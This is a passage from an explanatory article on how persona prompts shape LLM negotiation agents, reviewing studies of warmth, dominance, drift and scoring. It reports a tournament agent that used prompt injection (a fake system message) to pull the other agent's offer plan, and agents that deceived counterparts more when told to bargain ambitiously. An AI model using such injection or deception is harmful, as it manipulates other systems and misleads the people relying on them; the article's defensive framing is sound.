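This causes a problem when the target changes during a negotiation. Suppose the lowest price is $1,000, the target is $1,020 and the broker has ten rounds. In round 2 it offers about $1,007. If the target then rises to $1,060, the new curve gives about $1,005 for round 3. The broker would lower its offer even though it can afford to pay more, and the carrier may see this as bad faith. Nguyen and colleagues have the agent find the point on the new curve that matches or just exceeds its last offer, and continue from there. In this example it offers about $1,010. They prove that the agent never lowers an offer, however often the target changes.

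In simulated negotiations, this formula matched the savings and agreement rates of a broker run entirely by a 20-billion-parameter language model, while using a fraction of the computing power. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also supports computation, finding that purpose-built statistical agents captured more value than people or agents based on GPT-4o.

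A model that receives only the finished offer also can't reveal the buyer's limit. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that sellers run by several small OpenAI models often disclosed their reservation prices early, against their instructions. A carrier can't get a higher price by hiding instructions in a message either, because the model doesn't set the price.

But a formula like this one has no term for the carrier's gain, so the broker is competitive no matter how warmly the model writes. Nguyen and colleagues measure carrier retention by the agreement rate, although a carrier may sign once and not come back. The guarantee against taking back an offer applies only when price is the sole issue, so it does not help with trades such as offer D.

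The agent in *TradeWar* (2026) uses a language model to word its messages and propose terms from a separate plan. Before the agent signs, an algorithm catches terms that are impossible or contradict the plan, but it does not stop the agent from accepting a poor deal.

### What a persona does to the price

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of setting the attitude only in the prompt. A seller had an item that cost 40 to make, and a buyer was willing to pay up to 60. Six models, mostly from 2024, played 1,737 games with seven personas. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below.

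| Persona | Seller's win rate | Average price as seller | Buyer's win rate | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 55.96 | 63% | 46.38 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.08 | 62% | 47.04 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.57 | 55% | 49.04 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.50 | 61% | 46.74 |
| No persona | 33% | 47.54 | 48% | 50.99 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.88 | 42% | 52.39 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.63 | 44% | 52.33 |

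A seller with a competitive persona got about 12 more than one with an altruistic persona, when the seller's cost and the buyer's limit were 20 apart. The two sides negotiated only over price, so a cooperative agent could not trade one issue for another and could only give money away. These results show what a cooperative prompt costs its user when price is the only issue, but not what the user might gain from it when there are several.

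The average price also differed surprisingly with the winner, at 59.53 when sellers won and 41.35 when buyers won. Either the winner usually took nearly all the gains from the deal, or some agents agreed to prices beyond their own limits.

The effect of a persona depends on the model. Jeon and colleagues estimated that personas moved the price almost twice as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for GPT-4 Turbo. Win rates also differed between models. Across all personas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 68% of its games as seller, while Gemini 1.5 Flash won 5%.

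A prompt can also express attitude as a number. Psychologists express social value orientation, a measure of concern for others, as an angle. At 0° an agent cares only about its own reward, and at 45° it gives the others' average reward equal weight, so the tangent of the angle corresponds to *k*. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), agents with low angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. But the paper suggests that such prompts may not fully override a model's tendency to help others, so a designer has to measure how each angle affects a particular model. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) does this for a turn-based game, fitting a separate curve for each model.

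### Agents that concede but never accept

Harsh wording in an agent's prompt can stop it from reaching a deal. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026), pairs of agents given the same personality bargained over consumer products. The disagreeable prompt called the agent very unkind, selfish, cold and harsh. A milder version described it as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus.

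| Model | Disagreeable | Milder wording | No personality | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 16% | 37% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 7% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 10% | 31% | 60% |

The figures are the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. (The paper also gives 40% for Claude Sonnet 4 without a personality.)

The disagreeable agents still bargained. GPT-4o with a disagreeable personality moved away from its opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% without a personality, but it almost never accepted an offer. Such an agent gives up value without getting a deal. A designer who wants a tough buyer should describe the behaviour, for instance by stating a minimum utility and when to accept, and avoid words for an unpleasant character.

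In Jeon and colleagues' games, however, competitive sellers failed to reach agreement in at most 4% of cases. Their prompt told them to pursue a good price aggressively, and they often faced a milder partner. Agreeable agents reached agreement more often, but this isn't necessarily good for their users, because the agreement rate doesn't show what price the agents accepted.

Telling an agent to negotiate hard can also make it less honest. In a multiplayer strategy game, *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) added an instruction to make ambitious requests and persuade the other side of their benefits. The instruction did not mention lying, but agents that received it deceived others significantly more often. A buyer that gave its agent such an instruction just to get a lower price could lose its supplier's trust.

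### Agreeable people and agreeable models

Research on human negotiators is a poor guide to how a personality prompt will affect a model. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 disputes between people with 1,000 between models. In each dispute, a buyer who had ordered a sports jersey for a sick nephew argued with the seller about a refund, bad reviews and apologies. The models were given personality profiles drawn from the same distribution as the people's.

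No personality trait significantly predicted people's scores. In all three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash), more agreeable agents scored lower. Claude also scored higher when its partner was agreeable, so at least some of the points agreeable agents lost went to their partners. Neuroticism affected whether people accepted an offer, but none of the models reproduced this effect.

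The set-up may explain part of the difference. The researchers gave the apology more weight in the agreeable models' scoring, following a pattern in the human data, and this changed how many points each outcome was worth to those models. They also used only one style of prompt, and different wording might give different results.

The models also made proposals from the start, conceded earlier than people and changed their tactics little as the dispute went on. People tended to start with facts and move on to interests, proposals and concessions. If a supplier's manager expects to discuss the problem first, an early concession may achieve less than the same concession later.

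### Where model agents lose or give away value

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on an order quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. No prompt gave the agents a personality.

When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the two sides agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible value. Most of the missing value came from poorly chosen quantities. Failed negotiations accounted for about a quarter of it and loss-making contracts for an eighth.

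| Model tier | Value captured | Average rounds | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Nearly all the loss-making contracts involved the two oldest models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, even though every agent's prompt included an instruction to reject such deals. A program that calculates the profit before the agent accepts would prevent them. This check is worth having for any model because it adds almost no overhead.

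Delay destroyed much more value. Rational agents would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. After the discount for delay, they kept 66% of the possible value, compared with 96% for rational agents. However, the discount was between 10% and 60% per round, and a round between two models takes seconds, so losses this large would occur only if something slow, such as a manager's approval, came between rounds.

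How the models divided the value also depended on which company made them. The buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. As sellers against the other two companies' flagship models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the value and Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. A model therefore has a default attitude even when the designer's prompt doesn't set one, and that default may be generous to the other side.

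These differences persisted when Liang and Xu had the agents exchange only numbers, with no messages. The models' attitudes must therefore lie partly in how they choose offers, so changing an agent's tone may leave much of its attitude unchanged. Removing the messages also reduced agreements to 96.4% and captured value to 92.8%.

A prompt can change how a deal is divided without mentioning attitude. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side lost from delay. Buyers got a 71% share when they were patient and the seller was not, and 40% when only the seller was patient. In theory these shares should have been about 91% and 13%, so the models stayed closer to an even split. The experiment explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that, so a setting that works on average may do little in a particular deal.

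The prompt can state a different level of patience from the user's real one. When delay was moderately costly to the seller, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt exaggerated their patience. The best setting for buyers varied by model. The other side could always see the exaggerated figure and had no reason to doubt it, but a real supplier might doubt it.

### Whether a prompted attitude lasts

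A computed attitude stays the same until the program changes it. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, argue that prompted agents are steady too, at least compared with people, because they can stay warm towards a hostile partner and carry no resentment into the next negotiation. Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that the settings may not be evenly spaced, so raising warmth from 60 to 70 may have a different effect from raising it from 70 to 80.

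An assigned attitude may fade during a long conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms and had each talk to a neutral partner for 18 turns. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' own questionnaire answers hardly changed, but observers' ratings of the strongest persona's symptoms fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale. The drop was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The personas were unrelated to bargaining, but the result suggests that designers should check whether an agent is still cooperative by looking at its offers rather than by asking it.

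*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study that found significant drift even sooner, within eight rounds of LLaMA-2-70B, an old model, talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models gradually stop following their users' constraints and return to their default behaviour. If the default is agreeable, a competitive buyer is more likely to soften over time than a collaborative one is to harden.

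Designers have some remedies for drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from several families drifted from their normal assistant manner during long coding sessions. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens (roughly 60 words) moved all 23 models back towards it, while summarising the conversation did not reliably work. A similar exchange might restore a negotiator's attitude, though *ContextEcho* did not test this. *Point of Order* (2025) found that personas drifted less in long simulations when researchers trained them into the model instead of only describing them in a prompt.

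Most of the negotiations described here were too short for the negotiator's attitude to drift much. Drift is a greater risk for a buyer that negotiates a year of monthly orders in one conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that personas were very consistent across new conversations, with the assigned persona explaining about 90% of the variation in scores. The buyer could therefore start each month's negotiation in a new conversation, with the same instructions and an up-to-date record of what each side has given.

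## Measuring whether the strategy worked

To compare two strategies, a designer has to run many negotiations with each and score the results. One score is not enough, because a bad negotiator can do well on any single measure:

| Measure | A bad negotiator that scores well on it |
|---|---|
| Deal rate | Accepts every offer |
| Own utility per deal | Signs only with the easiest partners |
| Own utility per attempt | Squeezes a supplier it will need next month |
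| Joint utility | Leaves most of the gain to the other side |
| Closeness to an efficient deal | Gives the other side everything |
| Few turns | Takes the first offer, or walks out at once |
| Counterpart's subjective value | Buys goodwill with poor terms |
| Counterpart's willingness to deal again | Is so easy to exploit that everyone comes back |

### Counting the talks that fail

Suppose two buyers each try to place ten orders. The tough buyer insists on offer D, worth 0.80 to it, and signs four contracts. The flexible buyer accepts the lowest price with the slowest delivery, worth 0.70 to it, and signs nine. When a negotiation fails, the buyer receives its reservation value.

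| | Tough buyer | Flexible buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Deals in ten attempts | 4 | 9 |
| Utility per deal | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Utility per attempt, fallback worth 0.35 | 0.530 | 0.665 |
| Utility per attempt, fallback worth 0.65 | 0.710 | 0.695 |
| Utility per attempt, failures scored as 0 | 0.320 | 0.630 |

The tough buyer gets more from each deal it signs but does worse over the ten attempts, unless its fallback is worth more than 0.62. ASTRA's offer module also lost much of its advantage to walk-aways. Scoring a failure as zero exaggerates the harm of toughness for an agent with a good alternative, so the designer should score it at the value of the agent's real fallback.

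Less obviously, an agent can raise its average utility per deal by failing to close difficult deals. Suppose the best deal any buyer can get is worth 0.80 with an easy supplier and 0.60 with a difficult one. A buyer that gets the best deal from equal numbers of both averages 0.70. One that signs only with the easy suppliers averages 0.80, although it did no better with any of them. A lower average per deal therefore doesn't prove that an agent conceded more, because it may have closed deals that others lost.

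### Value that neither side got

A deal's joint utility doesn't always show whether it is efficient. The halfway deal and the deal with the lowest price and the fastest delivery both have a joint utility of 1.00, but only the second is efficient. If the buyer and supplier moved from the halfway deal to *p* = 0.286 and *d* = 1, the buyer would still get 0.50 and the supplier would get 0.786 instead of 0.50. The supplier's gain of 0.286 is a simple measure of how far the halfway deal is from efficient.

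Calculating this gap requires both sides' formulas. A designer has both in a simulation, but with a real supplier the result is only as accurate as the counterpart model.

### A tournament of prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of attitude in language-model negotiators, a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Each prompt had to work in any role. The researchers judged the agents on the value they claimed, the joint value they created, their counterparts' subjective value, and the number of messages they used.

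Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow the entrant's advice. In the first round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

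Each agent met every other agent in both roles, so none could do well just by drawing weak opponents or the easier role. A benchmark can also correct for uneven roles statistically, as *PieArena* does. *PieArena* uses cases from business-school negotiation courses and estimates how uncertain its rankings are.

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and advocating for one's own). The traits were rated separately, so a prompt could score high or low on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

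The ratings describe what the prompts asked for, but the transcripts suggest that the agents mostly followed them. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed thanks more often and used more positive language. Dominant agents expressed thanks less often and had longer conversations.

### What 50 points of warmth were worth

The next table uses the researchers' regression results to estimate how an agent's earnings would change if its prompt scored 50 points higher on one trait and the same on the other. A failed negotiation counted as $0 above the fallback in the price negotiations, and as 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in the contract negotiations. An asterisk marks estimates that were not statistically significant.

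| Negotiation | Warmer, all attempts | Warmer, deals only | More dominant, all attempts | More dominant, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | −$1* | +$0.50* |
| Used chair | +$3 | −$1* | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points* | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points* | +10 points* |

Warmer agents earned more over all attempts in every negotiation because they reached more deals. They earned less per deal, though in the chair negotiation the drop could be due to chance. Between 25% and 37% of negotiations ended without a deal, depending on the exercise, and an extra 50 points of warmth raised the deal rate by roughly 10 percentage points.

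Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents succeed because fewer of their talks end without a deal, not because they get better terms. The figures support this but don't show why the terms were worse. Warm agents may have conceded more to everyone, or they may have saved talks with difficult partners where only poor terms were possible. To tell which, a designer would have to compare the terms warm and cold agents got from the same partner when both reached a deal.

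The evidence for dominance is weaker. Across all attempts, dominant agents earned significantly more only in the chair negotiation. Among attempts that ended in a deal, they also earned more in the employment negotiation. The paper says that dominance raises the risk of failure, but it reports no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four negotiations taken separately. The link is indirect, because dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

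In the two contract negotiations, a 50-point difference in warmth corresponded to a difference of slightly more than one standard deviation in the agents' average scores. But warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in earnings between individual negotiations, so a designer who tries two prompts five times each will learn almost nothing about which is better. In the competition, the rankings settled after about 200 negotiations per agent.

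Entrants' instincts were also a poor guide to what worked. After seeing how their agents compared with the others in the first round, people who entered both rounds tended to make their prompts less warm and more dominant for the second, even though warmer agents had earned more in the first.

### When satisfaction mostly measures agreement

Warm agents also did better on joint value and on their counterparts' satisfaction. Both measures depended heavily on whether the negotiators reached a deal, so these may not be separate successes.

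The measure of joint value was in effect a second measure of the deal rate, because almost every employment contract that the agents signed was worth about the same to the two sides together. The contracts were worth about 4,290 points, with a standard deviation of about 90, and a failed negotiation was worth 1,000. If 69% of negotiations ended in a contract and 31% failed, the average would be about 3,270. The actual average was 3,267.

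Satisfaction followed much the same pattern. Warm agents left their counterparts more satisfied almost entirely because they reached more deals. After each negotiation, the counterpart filled in the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire about the outcome, the fairness of the process and the relationship, with answers from 1 to 7. Counterparts that had reached a deal gave ratings of about 5.7 in every exercise, and a 50-point difference in warmth changed these ratings by at most 0.02. Averages that included failed talks were lower, between 4.4 and 5.1, which implies that ratings after failed talks averaged between 2.3 and 3.4.

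The counterparts were also language models. To check how well their ratings reflect people's, Vaccaro and colleagues took 228 ratings from people who had negotiated with a person or an AI. They gave a model the transcripts of those negotiations and asked it to fill in the same questionnaire in each person's role. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.576, so the model's ratings account for about a third of the variation in people's.

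That is good enough for a rough comparison of many prompts, but it doesn't show that a model can distinguish a pleasant agreement from an unpleasant one. A buyer that wants to keep its supplier needs to make that distinction. A designer could test whether the model can do so by recalculating the correlation using only the negotiations that ended in a deal.

### A ruthless agent, a therapist and a trickster

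MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled both to reach deals and to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above everything else, and then to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well on reaching deals, its own share, joint value and satisfaction.

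An agent called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, a tactic that would hardly work on a person. It sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising that the answers would stay hidden. It then used the answers to push for better terms. The tactic made it one of the best agents at claiming value but also put it in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which held back its overall ranking. A designer who looked only at utility would have picked it. Designers should also test a buyer's agent against prompt injection, since a supplier's agent may try it.

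The overall winner, "NegoMate", reasoned about its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making offers, and kept this reasoning hidden. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations, and only one other agent left its counterparts more satisfied. Many current models reason before they answer without being told to, so instructing them to do so may be less of an advantage now.

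### Why warmth may not be the cause

The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and the researchers scored the prompts afterwards. An entrant who asked for warmth may also have written a better prompt in other ways, such as by telling the agent to find out what the other side needs or to compare each offer with its fallback. Some of warmth's apparent benefit may come from those instructions, since the main regressions adjusted only for dominance.

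The scoring adds to the problem. When the researchers explained warmth to GPT-4.5, they gave the example of a prompt about raising the counterpart's subjective value, which entrants knew was one of the four judging criteria. An entrant could therefore have ended up with a "warm" prompt just by paying attention to the rules. Similarly, the explanation of dominance mentioned using one's fallback and responding well to counteroffers, which partly depend on skill.

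Having each agent meet every other agent removes the luck in who faces whom, but these differences between entrants remain. The large number of negotiations also helps less than it seems to, because the 115,836 negotiations in the final round compared only 197 prompts.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which "nice" programs did best at a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game. The comparison is loose because Axelrod's programs met the same partner many times and could punish bad behaviour, while these agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. A dissatisfied counterpart could walk away, but it could not retaliate in a later negotiation by raising its price.

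### Setting warmth and dominance on purpose

Vaccaro and Curhan propose an experiment that could settle some of this. Researchers would assign each agent a target for warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 on each, instead of scoring these traits after the fact. They would vary one trait at a time in small steps and keep the rest of the prompt the same, so that any difference in results would come from the changed instruction and not from who wrote the prompt. They would also check that the agents' behaviour matched the targets.

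The same method could vary the partner and the situation. Earlier studies of people have found conflicting evidence on whether warmth helps in bargaining over price alone, and Vaccaro and Curhan suspect that this is partly because each study compared only a few broad types of behaviour. Their design would pair every level of warmth with every other, in negotiations over one issue or several, with equal or unequal power. Curhan expects power to matter. He says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even if the other side is cold or disrespectful.

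Vaccaro and Curhan also suggest two tests, neither of which has results so far. The first is whether an agent should start warm and become dominant later. The second is whether warmth brings little benefit at first but more over repeated negotiations, which matters more to a buyer who places a monthly order.

Even with random assignment, an instruction to be warm may change the agent's offers as well as its wording, so a designer would not know which of the two keeps the other side negotiating. One solution is to calculate the offers outside the model, as the freight broker's agent does, and vary only the wording. If friendly wording alone raised the deal rate, a buyer could close more deals without making extra concessions.

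The result may also depend on how often talks fail. In Liang and Xu's experiments with mostly newer models, copies of the same model almost always reached agreement. If warmth helps mainly by preventing failures, it would help little there, and any disadvantage it has within a deal would remain. But their agents had no assigned personalities, so an aggressive prompt could bring the failures back.

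### Hard and soft bargaining between people

Researchers have studied the same trade-off in people for much longer. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, combined 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Hard bargaining led to better economic results, and soft bargaining led to better social and emotional ones. There is much less evidence for the social and emotional finding, which rests on 30 measured effects, compared with 135 for the economic one.

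The finding on hard bargaining fits the chair negotiation, where dominant agents claimed more. The finding on soft bargaining seems to conflict with the competition's results, where warm agents earned more over all attempts even when price was the only issue. But a soft bargainer makes concessions, while a warm agent may be friendly and concede nothing, so the two results concern somewhat different behaviour. Failure rates may also explain some of the difference. If people in an experiment nearly always reach a deal, being pleasant can't earn them much by preventing failures.

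### One cooperator and one individualist

*The Best of Both Worlds?* (Acar-Burkay, Schei and Warlop, 2020) reports an experiment with two kinds of motive. In it, 108 pairs of business students negotiated a patent licence, with 25 minutes to agree on a fee, a duration and a royalty. The seller cared most about the fee and the buyer about the royalty, so they could create value by trading one for the other.

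The researchers gave half the students instructions from their "management" to maximise their own profit, and told the other half to maximise the joint profit. A lottery for a tablet computer gave each student a reason to follow the instructions. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, differences in the results can't be due to better negotiators choosing to cooperate.

The highest possible joint profit was 5,200, and splitting every issue down the middle gave 4,000. The two ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

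| Pair | Joint profit | Share of the possible gain over splitting every issue | Relationship rating | Willing to negotiate again, seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two individualists | 4,484 | 40% | 4.58 | 4.37 |
| Two cooperators | 4,482 | 40% | 5.32 | 5.62 |
| One of each | 4,726 | 60% | 5.03 | 5.17 |

The mixed pairs reached 91% of the maximum and the others 86%. Measured from the halfway deal, which anyone can find without learning the other side's priorities, the mixed pairs gained 50% more than the others. Both comparisons are correct, but the first makes the difference look small, and the second is a better measure of how well the pairs negotiated.

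Pairs of one cooperator and one individualist did better because they spent more of the conversation on problem solving, such as asking about priorities and proposing trades. Pairs of individualists argued more, while pairs of cooperators spent more time on the relationship and found no more value than the individualists. This fits the earlier evidence that caring about the other side raises joint gains only when negotiators also resist yielding.

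Individualists took most of the extra value in mixed pairs, earning 2,453 on average, compared with 2,242 when they faced each other. Cooperators earned 2,272 in mixed pairs and 2,241 with another cooperator, so they did no worse against an individualist. The two sides of a mixed pair also rated the relationship equally well. These results are encouraging for a collaborative buyer with a competitive supplier, although the supplier would get most of the benefit.

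The main results leave out three pairs that failed to agree, two mixed and one cooperative. Counting each as zero lowers the mixed average to 4,540 and the cooperative average to 4,328, while the individualists stay at 4,484. The mixed pairs' lead over the individualists shrinks from 242 to 56, so very few failures can remove most of an advantage. However, two failures in 51 mixed pairs could easily be bad luck, and Acar-Burkay and colleagues report that including the failed pairs did not change the direction of their results.

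As in the competition, the side that pushed for itself tended to get the larger share of a deal. The results on joint value also agree when the comparison covers only completed deals. Warm agents created more joint value overall and pairs of cooperators did not, but among completed deals, warmth made no significant difference either.

The results for people and models differ more on satisfaction. Among people who reached a deal, pairs of cooperators rated their relationship 0.74 points higher than pairs of individualists did. Among the models, warmth hardly changed the ratings of a completed deal. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but one possibility is that a model acting as a counterpart does not detect differences in treatment that a person would notice. Until someone tests this, a designer whose supplier uses human negotiators should collect ratings from people.

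### Whether goodwill pays later

A good relationship rating is useful to the buyer only if it changes what the supplier does next. Acar-Burkay and colleagues wrote to the students again seven months later. The students' original relationship ratings explained about 20% of the variation in whether they wanted to negotiate with the same person again, while their profit explained none of it. The students also said they remembered their feelings about the negotiation better than the facts.

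Only 87 of the 216 students replied, and the researchers used 85 of the replies. Those who replied may have had stronger memories of the negotiation than those who did not. The students also said only what they would like to do, and wanting to negotiate with someone again does not always reflect a good opinion of them, since a supplier may want to meet a buyer again because the buyer gives in easily.

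Acar-Burkay and colleagues cite work by Curhan and colleagues from 2009 and 2010, in which people's feelings about a negotiation predicted later outcomes, such as job satisfaction, better than the economic result did. Vaccaro and Curhan report that higher subjective value in one negotiation predicts better economic results in the next, but they also cite evidence that a satisfying negotiation can make people overconfident, so that they do worse the next time.

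A satisfied supplier may return next month and bargain better, but the buyer gains from this only if the two create more value together or the supplier gives something back. If a program negotiates for the supplier, these findings apply only to the people behind it, such as a manager who decides whether to renew a contract.

A designer can check this without a questionnaire by recording, after each deal, whether the supplier accepts the next order, how ambitious its next opening offer is, and whether the goods arrive on time. With one order a month, a single supplier provides only 12 observations a year. A company with hundreds of suppliers could randomly assign each one a warmer or tougher agent for a year, then compare total utility between the two groups over all orders, including those the suppliers turned down.
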